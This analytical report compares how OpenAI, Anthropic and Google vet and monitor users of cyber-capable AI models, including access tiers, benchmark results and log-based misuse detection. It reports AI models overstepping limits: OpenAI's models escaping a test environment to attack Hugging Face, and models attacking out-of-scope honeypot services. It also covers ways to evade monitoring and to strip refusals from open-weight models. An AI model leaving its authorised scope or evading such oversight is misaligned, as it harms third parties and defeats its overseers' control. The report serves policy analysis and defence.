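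OpenAI now generally requires customers with zero data retention to use what it calls Private Safety Processing. Under this arrangement, described in IT-Administrator's *OpenAI schickt GPT-6 Cyber auf Bug-Jagd*, the customer keeps encrypted logs in its own storage for 30 days, and automated checks examine them for misuse spread over many requests. OpenAI's staff don't see the prompts or answers, so detecting misuse depends heavily on how good the automated checks are.

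OpenAI leaves some precautions to the customer. Its coding tool, Codex, has an auto-review mode that checks actions needing special permission before the model takes them, and can block destructive ones. In August OpenAI strongly encouraged Daybreak customers to use this mode instead of giving the model full access, but did not require it. It also advised them to run security work in isolated environments, to test that the isolation holds, and to specify which systems the model may touch. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had discovered that its own models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

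### How good GPT-6 Cyber is

GPT-6 Cyber is a version of GPT-6 Astra with further training in security work. OpenAI rates both models Critical. Nearly all the published evidence about GPT-6 Cyber comes from OpenAI's own tests.

| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-6 Cyber | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitGym | Exploit a specified vulnerability in a remote target | 48.5% | GPT-5.6-Cyber 32.1%; Astra 42.4% |
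| Web penetration test | Find flaws in web applications without their source code | 40.3% | Astra 32.0% |
| RemoteExploitBench | Exploit known flaws in applications such as GitLab and Jenkins | 95% | Astra under Blue refused every task |
| ExploitGym Honeypot | Leave services outside the permitted scope alone | 99.93% | GPT-5.6-Cyber 94.49% |

On ExploitGym, GPT-6 Cyber beat its predecessor by 16.4 percentage points. Astra, without the special training, had beaten the same predecessor by 10.3 points, so most of the improvement probably came from the stronger underlying model. OpenAI moved ExploitGym to a new, more isolated set-up in August, so scores it published before then can't be compared with later ones.

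The RemoteExploitBench result reflects permission more than skill. According to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Cyber To Find And Fix Security Flaws* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber failed only one task, because it could not get an exploit to work remotely. If one failure lowers the score by 5%, the test has only about 20 tasks. Astra under Blue refused all of them, so the test doesn't show how many it could have solved.

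OpenAI designed the honeypot test after the Hugging Face incident. The model has to attack one target near easily hacked services that it has no permission to touch, such as a store of software packages. GPT-6 Cyber attacked these services in 0.07% of cases, or about one in 1,400, compared with about one in 18 for GPT-5.6-Cyber. When OpenAI added the safety instructions it uses in deployment, GPT-6 Cyber stayed within scope every time.

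This is a large improvement, and it matters to customers who let the model run unattended. But the model may have learned to handle this kind of situation rather than to stay within bounds in general. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, relaying a CyberScoop report, says the model's training included a simulation of the Hugging Face incident. Real networks also have less obvious boundaries, for example when a client's website depends on someone else's server.

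The test also doesn't check whether the user had the right to set the scope. If a criminal names a hospital's network as the target, a model that attacks only that network has stayed within scope.

### What the Cyber models have found

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber model also found two flaws in real software, both in V8. In one, V8's compiler skipped a safety check when converting values to whole numbers, which could produce an unexpectedly large number. If a program then used that number as a position in a list, an attacker could read or overwrite memory beyond the list's end. The other flaw let an attacker escape V8's internal sandbox, though not necessarily the browser's outer one. OpenAI reported its findings to Google, which fixed the compiler flaw and gave it a CVE number, so the evidence for that flaw doesn't come only from OpenAI.

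OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox that Mozilla rated high severity, and 30 known problems that were more serious than people had thought. Mozilla credited OpenAI's researchers with several of the fixes in its security notice for Firefox 159, published on 27 October. Firefox engineer Brian Grinstead said the model found these flaws even after several generations of frontier models had helped harden the browser.

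The 81 flaws are not comparable with the 271 Firefox vulnerabilities that Mozilla fixed with Mythos Preview in the spring, because OpenAI counted only serious flaws and searched Firefox after earlier models had already helped remove many. Firefox also changes with every release, so some of the 81 may be in code written after those earlier searches.

The Linux project was larger. OpenAI's automated system flagged 2,308 possible problems in the kernel and reproduced 1,724 of them. It built working exploits for 948, including the 588 that were previously unknown. GPT-5.6 Sol, using the same system, built 166. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, reports that the bug hunt cost $1.2 million. If all of that money was spent on Linux, each working exploit cost about $1,270, which many criminal groups could afford if they had the model.

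All 948 exploits are for local privilege escalation, which gives full control of a machine to someone who already has limited access to it. OpenAI also ran the exploits in controlled environments, and a real server may have different settings or extra protections. These limits make the results less alarming than the total alone would be, but criminals often get limited access first, for instance with a stolen password.

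Many of the flaws were still unpatched at the launch. The Vanguard USA, again citing CyberScoop, says the owners had patched everything OpenAI reported. But Help Net Security reported fixes for many, not all, of the Firefox flaws, and ETV Bharat said some Linux fixes were still in progress. As with Glasswing, a model can find flaws faster than people can review and install the fixes.

### Tests on industrial systems

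OpenAI treats power stations, waterworks and similar sites separately, because a mistake there can do physical damage. It worked with Dragos, an industrial security firm, to test Red models on a mock power plant. The tests moved from harmless steps, such as mapping the network, to extracting sensitive data and giving devices unauthorised commands.

Rob T. Lee, Dragos's chief AI officer, said the firm had told the model almost nothing about the plant. The model distinguished the industrial equipment from ordinary computers, then found two zero-days in engineering software that manages data for protective relays, the devices that cut the power when something goes wrong. The flaws exposed the relays' settings and the logic that determines when circuit breakers trip.

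OpenAI tightened its safeguards after the tests but chose not to try to block every dangerous request, because that would also stop legitimate testers. It plans to extend the work to a wider group of security providers, infrastructure operators and national laboratories. Most hospitals and small utilities will not be in that group and will have to rely on what its members find and share.

### Does OpenAI decide who gets to defend themselves?

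OpenAI's principle fits Blue fairly well. Anyone who does security work can apply, the company publishes what it looks for, and an applicant doesn't need to run software that 100 million people depend on. OpenAI says thousands of security professionals take part in Daybreak, but the figure doesn't separate Blue from Red or include the people OpenAI turned away, so it is of little use for judging how hard it is to get in.

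The principle fits GPT-6 Cyber poorly. A customer needs approval for Red and then separate approval for the model, and at launch OpenAI chose which approved Red customers would get it first. Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks, Calif and Cisco were among the companies already using it. A small firm in Red had satisfied OpenAI that it was legitimate and needed advanced tools, but could still be left out. During that first stage, OpenAI was centrally deciding who got its best defensive tool, so GPT-6 Cyber belonged to the closed tier.

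OpenAI can reasonably defend the staged release. Its April post had already said that models it made more permissive would need more restrictive deployment. Starting with a small group also gives the company a chance to fix problems before thousands of people have the model. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI planned to extend the staged release to all approved Red customers over the coming weeks, and that it opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all of them on the day of the launch. If OpenAI keeps to that plan, its choice of first customers will affect only the order in which approved customers get access.

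But a few weeks matter if OpenAI is right that defenders have only a short time before attackers catch up. OpenAI made a similar point in June, when the US government had it limit GPT-5.6 to a small group. It wrote that such a process should not become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from cyber defenders, among others. Red customers waiting for GPT-6 Cyber could make the same objection to OpenAI, although the company was holding back one specialised model and they still had its predecessor.

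The programme has also moved away from the automatic decisions that OpenAI described in April. It began with an automated identity check and now includes reviews, separate approvals and a judgement about each applicant's value to cybersecurity. More dangerous models may justify these additions. OpenAI could still come closer to its principle by publishing the criteria for GPT-6 Cyber and the number of applicants it rejects at each level.

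## Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and its three tiers

Anthropic moved in the opposite direction from OpenAI, starting with stricter access rules and then loosening them. Until October 2026, only organisations it had picked could work with Claude Mythos directly. It ran a separate application programme for people who wanted fewer blocks on its other models. On 6 October, Anthropic merged the two into an enlarged Cyber Verification Program (CVP) with three tiers, called Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Individual researchers can now apply to use Mythos, though safeguards still block much of what it can do.

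### The single-level programme

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, it added classifiers that blocked risky security requests. AppSec Santa (2026) describes a practitioner who asked Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to explain how a worm targeting Claude Code stole login tokens. The tool refused and linked to the Cyber Verification Program (CVP). The programme was free and had one level of access, for Opus and Sonnet models only. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* divides the blocked work into two groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, stayed blocked for everyone. Approved applicants could do "high risk dual use" work, such as exploiting vulnerabilities. Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days, and offered an appeal form because it expected to reject some eligible applicants by mistake.

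When the programme had a single level, Anthropic had to give people who only study malware the same permissions as people who build exploits. In August it said it planned to expand the programme, and the October version separates these two kinds of work.

### The rules since October

According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), every tier includes the company's most capable models, which at the time were Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has since added Mythos 5.2. The tiers therefore differ in their safeguards, whereas OpenAI's Daybreak Red gives testers separate models trained for security work. The table shows the rules as they appeared on the programme's help page in early December.

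| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Security operations, incident response, malware analysis, detecting attacks, assessing and confirming vulnerabilities | Authorised penetration testing and red teaming, developing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Organisations on Enterprise or API plans | Organisations on Enterprise or API plans |
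| Evidence | Proof of identity, or of the business; a description of the work | The same, plus proof of a genuine testing team or firm | Proof of authority to test such systems; an account of what Red Team Access does not allow |
| Security controls | Multi-factor authentication; API keys replaced at least weekly (both rules tighten on 15 December) | Phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, company accounts and devices, outbound network controls, background checks, limits on API keys | The same, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
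| Users | No default limit for organisations; one person for individual access | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target review time | Two days | Two weeks, but currently longer | None |
| Prohibited | Mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, any request with stated malicious intent | The same | The same |

Defense Access and Red Team Access are verified tiers because Anthropic publishes what applicants have to show. Specialized Access is a closed tier because Anthropic and the US government review each organisation individually.

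The last row lists only what Anthropic prohibits everywhere. Help Net Security reports that Red Team users also face real-time blocks if they try to deploy ransomware or test high-risk safety systems. In every tier, the model may still refuse permitted work, or a classifier may block it. The CVP does not loosen Anthropic's safeguards on other subjects, such as biology.

The help page is inconsistent about API keys, the codes that programs use to identify themselves to Anthropic's service. Applicants for the two upper tiers must attest that they replace their keys at least every seven days, but the setup instructions require them to turn keys off. The stricter rule probably applies in practice, because a workspace stays inactive until it meets the setup requirements.

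Anthropic can also reject an applicant that meets the conditions in the table. In October it listed other factors it considers, including whether the organisation's main business is defensive and whether it mainly serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. It also considers the local legal environment and the risk that someone could compel the organisation to hand over its access. These concerns are reasonable, but an applicant will struggle to predict how Anthropic will judge them. A rejected organisation can reapply after seven days with better evidence, but better evidence won't help if the problem is the law of the country it operates in.

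### Internal use and work for customers

Approval for any tier covers only internal use, meaning security work on the member's own code, products and infrastructure. Interact Software's *Interact joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to strengthen enterprise intranet security* (2026) gives an example from Defense Access. Interact sells software for companies' internal websites, and its security team uses Mythos 5.1 to look for vulnerabilities in that software. The team tests in environments Interact controls, without touching customers' accounts or data. More than 1,500 organisations use the software and could benefit from any fixes, but none of them uses Mythos through Interact.

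A member that wants to do security work for its customers needs separate approval for each service or product it offers. Anthropic distinguishes three arrangements:

- **Managed service:** The member's own staff run the model and give the customer finished work that they have reviewed, such as a report. The customer never sends the model a prompt or sees its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications and aims to decide in about a week.
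- **Constrained product:** Customers use a defensive tool built on the model, but they cannot direct the model or see its raw output. In October Anthropic was only collecting expressions of interest. It now accepts applications from members with Defense Access, if they allow data retention.
- **Unconstrained product:** This covers everything else, including products that let customers prompt the model. Anthropic does not accept applications yet.

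Without these rules, an approved company could put a chat window on its website and let people Anthropic had never checked use the model with reduced safeguards. Claude Security similarly gives its customers findings and fixes but no direct access to Mythos. Anthropic may remove a member that serves customers without approval. But it can't see what a consultant emails to a client, so it partly has to trust members not to share raw output.

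The default works well for a company that wants to protect itself. It is much less useful to a penetration testing firm, because Red Team Access alone lets the firm attack its own office network but not a client's.

### How four applicants would fare

A regional hospital can probably get Defense Access, even though it was too small to meet the standard Anthropic gave for Glasswing's partners in June. NexPanamá's *Anthropic lanza una ampliación del programa de verificación cibernética*, a Spanish version of part of the announcement, lists regional hospitals among the infrastructure operators that qualify whatever their size. The owner of the hospital's Claude account applies once for the whole organisation. The applicant supplies the organisation's legal name, address and registration number, verifies their own identity, describes the work and attests to the login controls.

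The hospital could then use Mythos to take apart a suspicious file, investigate a break-in or confirm that a reported flaw affects its machines. It might also be able to use Mythos to search for flaws in the compiled program it bought years ago, which Fable will not do. The rules are less clear on this because they allow vulnerability analysis but mention reverse engineering only for malware.

Who gets the reduced safeguards also depends on the hospital's plan. On a Team plan, everyone in the organisation gets them, including a nurse who only uses Claude to plan shifts. On an Enterprise plan, an administrator can limit them to certain roles. If the hospital hires outside penetration testers, the testing firm needs its own approval.

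Bug hunters look for flaws in other companies' products and report them, often for a reward. Those who work alone apply as individuals, with a government photo ID and possibly a live selfie. Anthropic treats their work as internal use, even though the systems belong to someone else, if they work independently and follow the reward programme's rules. They need a paid plan, and those on the Pro plan must buy usage credits to use Mythos.

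It isn't clear how experienced she has to be. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* says researchers with a record of reported vulnerabilities can apply. The help page lists no such requirement for individuals, who must verify their identity, describe their work and accept the terms. A public record would probably help her, because Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, and a beginner with nothing published might have trouble.

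Individuals cannot go beyond Defense Access, so the bug hunter may use the model to confirm that a flaw is real, but not to develop an exploit, which is Red Team work. The two tasks overlap if she sends the request about the image library, "Prove that this bug is exploitable", because she is then asking the model to confirm a flaw by writing an exploit. The tier descriptions don't make clear whether the model should comply.

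A small penetration testing firm needs Red Team Access. An established firm can qualify with one of the following in its own name:

- a recent credit for finding a vulnerability with a CVE number
- authority to issue CVE numbers
- full membership of FIRST, an international association of security teams
- an accreditation such as CREST

A firm with none of these must instead have been registered for at least a year, publish information about its testing services, and employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security. It must also provide a redacted contract, a redacted test report or a client reference from the past 12 months.

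These demands seem fair for a firm that already has clients. The security controls may be harder to meet, since three people who work on their own laptops would have to switch to devices the firm controls and run background checks on each other. The firm then has to apply again to offer a managed service. At Anthropic's target speeds, the two reviews would together take about three weeks, but Anthropic says high demand is currently slowing Red Team reviews. A tester whose contract fixes the dates of a test could finish the job before she gets access. The firm can use Defense Access in the meantime if it qualifies, but only on its own systems until Anthropic approves it for work with customers.

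A freelance tester can't apply for Red Team Access as an individual. If she registers a one-person company, it won't have two certified testers, so she would need one of the proofs that established firms use. A CVE credit in her company's name is probably the easiest to get.

The tier a team needs for testing power grids depends on which systems it attacks. Red Team Access covers IT systems in critical industries, so the team can use it to test a grid operator's email and office network. For safety-critical systems, whose failure could cut the power, the team needs Specialized Access. To get it, the team has to show that it is authorised to test those systems and explain what it cannot do with Red Team Access. Using Red Team Access first may be the easiest way to find out.

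The government review makes the outcome and timing harder to predict, particularly for a team outside the United States. Anthropic also prohibits physical damage in every tier. A team may attack a grid's control systems to find out whether an intruder could cause such damage, so it would have to agree with Anthropic on how far a demonstration could go.

According to the help page, Defense Access suits most critical infrastructure operators, so most grid operators don't need this tier. Two days after the expansion, Anthropic (2026) announced a separate Critical Infrastructure Defense Program for people who protect operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. The program provides models, on-site engineers and threat research.

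### How much each tier unlocks

Anthropic tested the tiers with Opus 5.5, which it calls its most capable cyber model so far on its October help page. It used CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations under realistic constraints. The model attempted each of ten challenges five times under each set of safeguards.

| Access | Runs blocked | Runs completed |
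|---|---|---|
| None | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The model succeeded 67.6% of the time without safeguards and 68% of the time under Red Team Access, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026).

The two rates are less precise than their close match suggests. Fifty pass-or-fail runs can only give a multiple of 2%, so 67.6% must come from a different number of runs or a different way of scoring them. If the runs are independent, 34 successes in 50 are compatible with a true rate between about 54% and 79%. Repeated attempts at the same challenge probably aren't independent, so the range is probably wider. The absence of blocks is stronger evidence, because if the safeguards blocked 6% of such runs, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing none in 50,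 again assuming independence.

ETV Bharat treats the rate without safeguards as the result for Specialized Access, but the published results don't include a separate test of that tier. The rate is only an approximation, because Anthropic describes Specialized Access as having the fewest blocks, not none. The tier would probably add little on these ten challenges, since Red Team users met no blocks on them. Its advantage should appear in work that Red Team Access still blocks, such as attacks on high-risk safety systems.

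Under Defense Access, the safeguards blocked 46 runs and the other four succeeded. The four successes could all come from a single challenge whose steps look like ordinary defensive work, or from several. The blocked runs are also hard to interpret, because a block at any point counted. A run blocked at the second step would have given an attacker little, but one blocked just before the end might have given them most of an attack. The test also provides little evidence about what would happen if a dishonest member disguised requests or spread them over several conversations.

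Even so, the difference between the two tiers is large. Under Defense Access, Anthropic still relies heavily on safeguards to prevent misuse, so it can reasonably admit people quickly and on fairly light evidence. Red Team Access gives members nearly all of the model's ability on this test, so Anthropic has to prevent misuse there mainly by admitting the right people, protecting their accounts and noticing when somebody misuses one. OpenAI found a similar gap between Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red in its tests.

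### Who gets through the door

The evidence required for Red Team Access would stop a casual impostor. Someone with no registered company, testers or clients would struggle to invent all three, and Anthropic asks for links to public registries and certification directories instead of screenshots.

A recent CVE credit is probably the weakest of the listed proofs. A dishonest firm could use Fable to find a flaw in an open-source library, report it and collect the credit. The credit shows the firm can find vulnerabilities, but it is poor evidence that the firm will only attack systems it has permission to attack. Anthropic says matching one of its listed profiles does not guarantee approval, so a reviewer could still ask for more evidence.

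Applicants also attest to their own security controls, including the background checks, so a firm could lie about them. Some controls are easier to enforce. For Red Team and Specialized Access, a member can add only people on the team named in its application, and every administrator counts towards its user limit. A member that exceeds its limit in Claude Console, Anthropic's service for API customers, loses access in all its workspaces until it removes someone.

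### Stricter logins for Defense Access

Anthropic will require Defense Access members to log in with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication from 15 December 2026. This usually means a physical security key or something similar that works only with the genuine website. An attacker can use a fake login page to steal a six-digit code, but can't get anything useful from this kind of login that way.

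Members will also have to stop using API keys. A program sends its key with every request, and anyone who copies the key can use the account from elsewhere. Until 15 December, Defense Access permits keys that expire within seven days, so a thief has at most a week to use a stolen one. Anthropic recommends switching to Workload Identity Federation, in which a program proves its identity through the organisation's own login service. The program then receives a credential that Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* (2026) describes as short-lived and limited in what it can be used for. A thief who steals one has much less time to use it and may be able to do less with it.

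The change will be easy for a bank that already has such a system. A hospital with one administrator may have to buy security keys and rewrite the scripts that connect its software to Claude. But Defense Access has no default limit on the number of users in an organisation, and more users means more logins that a thief could steal. Some extra work seems justified, particularly since these accounts now give access to Mythos.

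### Keeping records of what members do

Monitoring is a central part of the CVP. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data, and by default a person must be able to review what the automated checks flag. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes the programme as an exchange in which security specialists accept closer monitoring and get Claude without its filters, though this overstates how much of the filtering Anthropic removes.

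Stored records can reveal an attack spread over several sessions. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) cites an operation that Anthropic described in September, which targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent gave attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Records also help reveal stolen accounts, because a thief's requests may look normal individually but together differ from the owner's usual activity.

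Many companies did not want Anthropic to keep these records. Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* reports that when Anthropic announced its 30-day retention rule for Mythos and Fable in June, it acknowledged that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) explains that regulated companies would have had to notify their own customers, rewrite contracts and satisfy internal rules on sensitive material, and that some could not use the models at all.

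Anthropic has exempted some organisations from data retention for Fable or Mythos. Those organisations can use every CVP model with zero data retention, as long as the work is internal. The help page does not restrict this exception to Defense Access. An exempt member of the Red Team tier could therefore face almost no blocks and leave no stored record of what its staff asked the model to do. Large, well-established companies are probably the most likely to have an exemption, which reduces the risk, but their employees might still misuse the model and thieves might target their accounts.

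### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) is Anthropic's attempt to monitor customers without holding their data. It works in four steps.

1. The customer's prompts and answers go into its own cloud storage, where it keeps them for 30 days, encrypted with its own keys.
2. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which scans the stored data in occasional 15-minute sessions. It looks for attacks spread over many requests, signs of stolen credentials and AI agents doing harmful things that their users did not ask for.
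3. If the software finds a possible problem, it creates a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. The case contains no prompts or answers, but the team can look these up in its own storage.
4. Anthropic also receives an alert, but its staff cannot read the data behind it.

Anthropic opened a public beta of EFS on 23 November, first through its own platform and the Amazon and Google clouds. In early December, the CVP's help page still described EFS as an option members would have once it became generally available. EFS matters most to those who use Claude through Amazon Bedrock. Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review that the CVP normally requires, so only organisations exempt from data retention can use the programme there.

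EFS is well suited to detecting a stolen account. If an alert flags a session at three in the morning, the customer can check whether one of its employees was working, which Anthropic could not easily do. But Help Net Security pointed out in September that the customer now has to staff the alert queue, and a hospital with one administrator may not look at it until the next day. Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, and those banks have security teams to handle the alerts.

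It offers much less protection when the customer is misusing the model, because the customer receives the alert and controls the evidence. Anthropic can withdraw a member's access, but it would have to decide from an alert without seeing the conversation that triggered it. A patient attacker might also avoid detection by spreading an operation over more than 30 days, so that records of the early steps are gone before the later ones look suspicious.

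OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which also keeps the logs in the customer's storage, has much the same weakness. OpenAI is also testing a system that would hide prompts and answers from the company even while its models process them. The more privacy a developer offers, the more it has to rely on automated checks and on admitting the right customers. If Anthropic let a three-person testing firm with Red Team Access use EFS, the person who misused the model might also be the one who received the alert.

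## Google's restricted models and open-weight models without access control

Google also leaves part of the monitoring to its customers. Organisations in its Fairwind Program, launched on 2 September 2026, must track which employees use its restricted security models and how. Google reviews each applicant but publishes less than Anthropic or OpenAI about how it decides. Developers of open-weight models cannot decide who uses their models, because anyone can download and run them without telling the developer.

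### Google's three restricted releases

On 21 July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a security model built on Google's fast, cheap Flash line. DeepMind planned a pilot for governments and trusted partners, who would use the model through CodeMender, an agent that finds flaws in code and writes fixes. Two further restricted releases came by the end of September.

| Model | Who got the restricted version | What the public got |
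|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber (July) | Governments and trusted partners, through CodeMender | The standard 3.5 Flash |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber (2 September) | Fairwind partners | 3.8 Flash, with safeguards against offensive cyber use |
| Gemini 4 Argon (30 September) | Fairwind partners and Google's own teams | Argon with safeguards, from 13 October |

Google's *Introducing Gemini 3.8 Flash and 3.8 Flash Cyber* says that the two models share a core, but not whether their parameters are identical, as Fable's and Mythos's are. According to Google, Flash Cyber has "a more permissive set of mitigations for cybersecurity", so Fairwind's members still face some safeguards, but fewer. Google also says it prioritized fixing vulnerabilities over exploiting them when it developed the model, which suits the image library's team better than the penetration tester.

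Google held back its flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, as well as a specialised one. *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (Help Net Security, 2026) and *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) both report that Fairwind's defenders would get a version without cyber guardrails. *Google’s flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* (The News) instead describes a version with specialised cybersecurity capabilities, which could mean extra training. None of the three articles makes clear whether Google only removed its classifiers or also changed the model's own refusals. That difference determined whether a tester of OpenAI's Daybreak Blue could get any help with advanced attacks.

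Google had not set a date for general release when it announced Argon. It wanted feedback from the first testers so it could adjust the safeguards, and it was taking part in the US government's voluntary process for pre-release access to models. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the wider release on 13 October. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* reports that consumers needed a paid AI Pro or Ultra subscription, and developers could use the model through Google's API.

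Fairwind's members had Argon to themselves for 13 days. That gave Google time to adjust its safeguards, but 13 days is very little time to find serious flaws, fix them and distribute the patches. The version without guardrails matters more to defenders because it stayed restricted after the public release.

### Who gets into Fairwind

Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, names three groups that Google admits first:

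- governments and national cyber authorities
- operators of critical infrastructure in healthcare, telecommunications, energy and finance
- core technology platforms, whose fixes protect millions of other users

Flynn, Google's vice president for security and privacy, reported more than 650 partners on launch day. Glasswing had roughly 200 after its June expansion. The numbers may not be comparable, because Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says only that "a set of" the partners get the restricted models. In October Google said it would admit hundreds more. Google displayed the logos of partner companies at the launch. It did not name the governments, according to The Next Web's *Google releases Gemini 3.8 Flash and a cybersecurity variant limited to governments* (2026).

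Partners may give access only to their internal cybersecurity, incident response or penetration testing teams. Each user needs their own login with phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication, and partners may not share or sell access. Google permits dual-use work such as authorised threat simulation, reverse engineering and malware analysis, provided it is for defence or academic research.

A regional hospital belongs to one of the priority groups and could use the model to examine a compiled program it bought years ago, since Google permits reverse engineering. It would apply through its Google Cloud account team, so it would have to be a Google Cloud customer. A bug hunter who works alone seems unable to get access, because the rules are written for organisations. A small testing firm might qualify, but it's unclear from the rules whether it could use the model on clients' systems or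 only on its own.

### Where Google has published less

Google says it has admission criteria and runs background checks on an applicant's security history and record of ethical operations. On its programme page, it doesn't say what evidence applicants must supply or how to appeal a rejection, and it promises a reply only "as soon as we can". Anthropic, by contrast, lists the credentials that qualify a testing firm, the maximum number of users in its upper tiers and its target review times. OpenAI publishes separate requirements for Daybreak Blue and Red. Based on what Google has published, Fairwind belongs to the closed tier despite its size, because applicants can't check in advance whether they qualify.

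Google is also vague about what its public safeguards allow. The 3.8 Flash announcement mentions safeguards against "cyber offense" but doesn't specify whether a user may, for example, search source code for flaws or write a proof of concept. BOL News' *Google restricts new Gemini AI model over misuse risks* reports that Argon is designed to refuse requests that could facilitate cyberattacks, which doesn't answer that question either. Anthropic, by contrast, lists the security tasks that Fable's users can and cannot do.

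The difference is smaller for safety testing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on cyber capability thresholds, external testing, and how well the cyber safeguards resist jailbreaks. Google also says monitors check Argon's reasoning and actions and can stop it mid-task.

Customers outside Fairwind can still get some of the benefit. Any Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender with publicly available models. Google's cloud security company, Wiz, also uses Argon in a programme called Scan for Good, which finds and fixes serious weaknesses in critical public infrastructure for free. Google says Argon found a critical flaw, missed by earlier frontier models, that could expose sensitive personal information in healthcare software used by hospitals worldwide. Google didn't name the software or say whether anyone had patched the flaw. A hospital with one administrator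 may gain more from such a service than from its own access to Argon, because someone else finds and fixes the flaws.

Google's charitable arm has also put $36 million into 35 clinics that give free, hands-on security help to more than 1,250 American hospitals, school districts and municipal utilities.

### How much the restriction holds back

Google's July tests suggest that its restricted model was only somewhat better than the public one at finding flaws. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* reports that Flash Cyber found 55 confirmed issues in Chrome's V8 engine, while the standard 3.5 Flash found 47 and Claude Opus 4.6 found 36. Flash Cyber found ten issues that both other models missed, but an attacker with the standard model would still have had 47 to work from. The test did not count exploits, where the restriction may make a bigger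 difference.

Google reported stronger results for 3.8 Flash Cyber. The Chrome security team found that it produced 2.6 times as many correct patches for Chrome vulnerabilities as the best commercial models. Another Google team used it to find a critical flaw in under two hours. On CWE-Bench, an outside test of patching, it solved 47.2% of tasks on the first attempt, slightly behind a leading frontier model's 47.8% but at a much lower cost. Low cost matters to defenders because they have to search all of their code repeatedly, while an attacker may need only one flaw.

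Most of these results come from Google's own teams, and some of the comparisons are uneven. In July, Google let CodeMender call Flash Cyber up to five times before producing one report on CyberGym, a test of finding vulnerabilities. Some competitors reported their own scores on the test. TechRepublic noted that Google had not published the model's false-alarm rate or how many of its patches maintainers accepted, and curl's experience with Mythos shows why those figures matter.

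### Why access controls fail on a downloaded model

The methods that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI use to restrict access all depend on customers sending requests to a computer that the developer or its partner controls. If the criminal with the image library instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on his own machine, he doesn't open an account with the developer, so it can't check his identity or ban him. His prompts and the model's answers stay on his machine, so the developer has no record of an attack that he spreads over several weeks.

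Classifiers don't restrict someone who runs an open-weight model on their own, because they are separate programs. The developer can publish one alongside the model, but the user can leave it switched off. The licence may prohibit attacks on other people's systems, but it is unlikely to deter someone who is already prepared to commit extortion.

A downloaded open-weight model keeps its trained refusals, but further training can weaken them while leaving most of the model's skill intact. A developer could try to leave material about hacking out of the original training data. But a model needs to understand how flaws work to fix them, and someone with a copy could try to teach it the missing material.

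The developer of an open-weight model also can't repair a safeguard in copies that people have already downloaded. It can release a safer version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it. Anthropic, by contrast, could respond to the Amazon jailbreak with a new classifier for every Fable user. A government order like the one that took Fable and Mythos offline in June might stop new downloads from the developer's website, but it would not delete existing copies.

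The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so many people use them through hosting companies, which can check customers and filter requests. This probably stops some casual misuse, but it does much less against a criminal group that can afford its own machines or rent general-purpose ones from a company that doesn't see which model the group is running.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

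In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 4 to 7 months behind the frontier on cyber tasks. That places them level with the frontier at some point between December 2025 and March 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High for cybersecurity, in the middle of that period. Open-weight models may therefore have been close to the level at which OpenAI began vetting users, though OpenAI's rating and AISI's comparison are different kinds of assessment. They were probably still behind Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April.

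How far open-weight models lag depends heavily on which models count as the frontier, and also on the task. An open-weight model could be four months behind the best model that the public can buy and considerably further behind one that only Glasswing's members can use. It might catch up quickly at finding flaws in source code but remain well behind at building an exploit chain against a hardened browser, which is the ability that earned Astra its Critical rating.

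The software around a model also affects its results. Google gets better results from a small model by calling it five times per report, and attackers can use similar methods with an open-weight model. A test that gives the model only basic tools could therefore make the lag look longer than it is in practice. A test that stops at a simulated break-in might make the lag look shorter, because real networks have defenders who notice intrusions.

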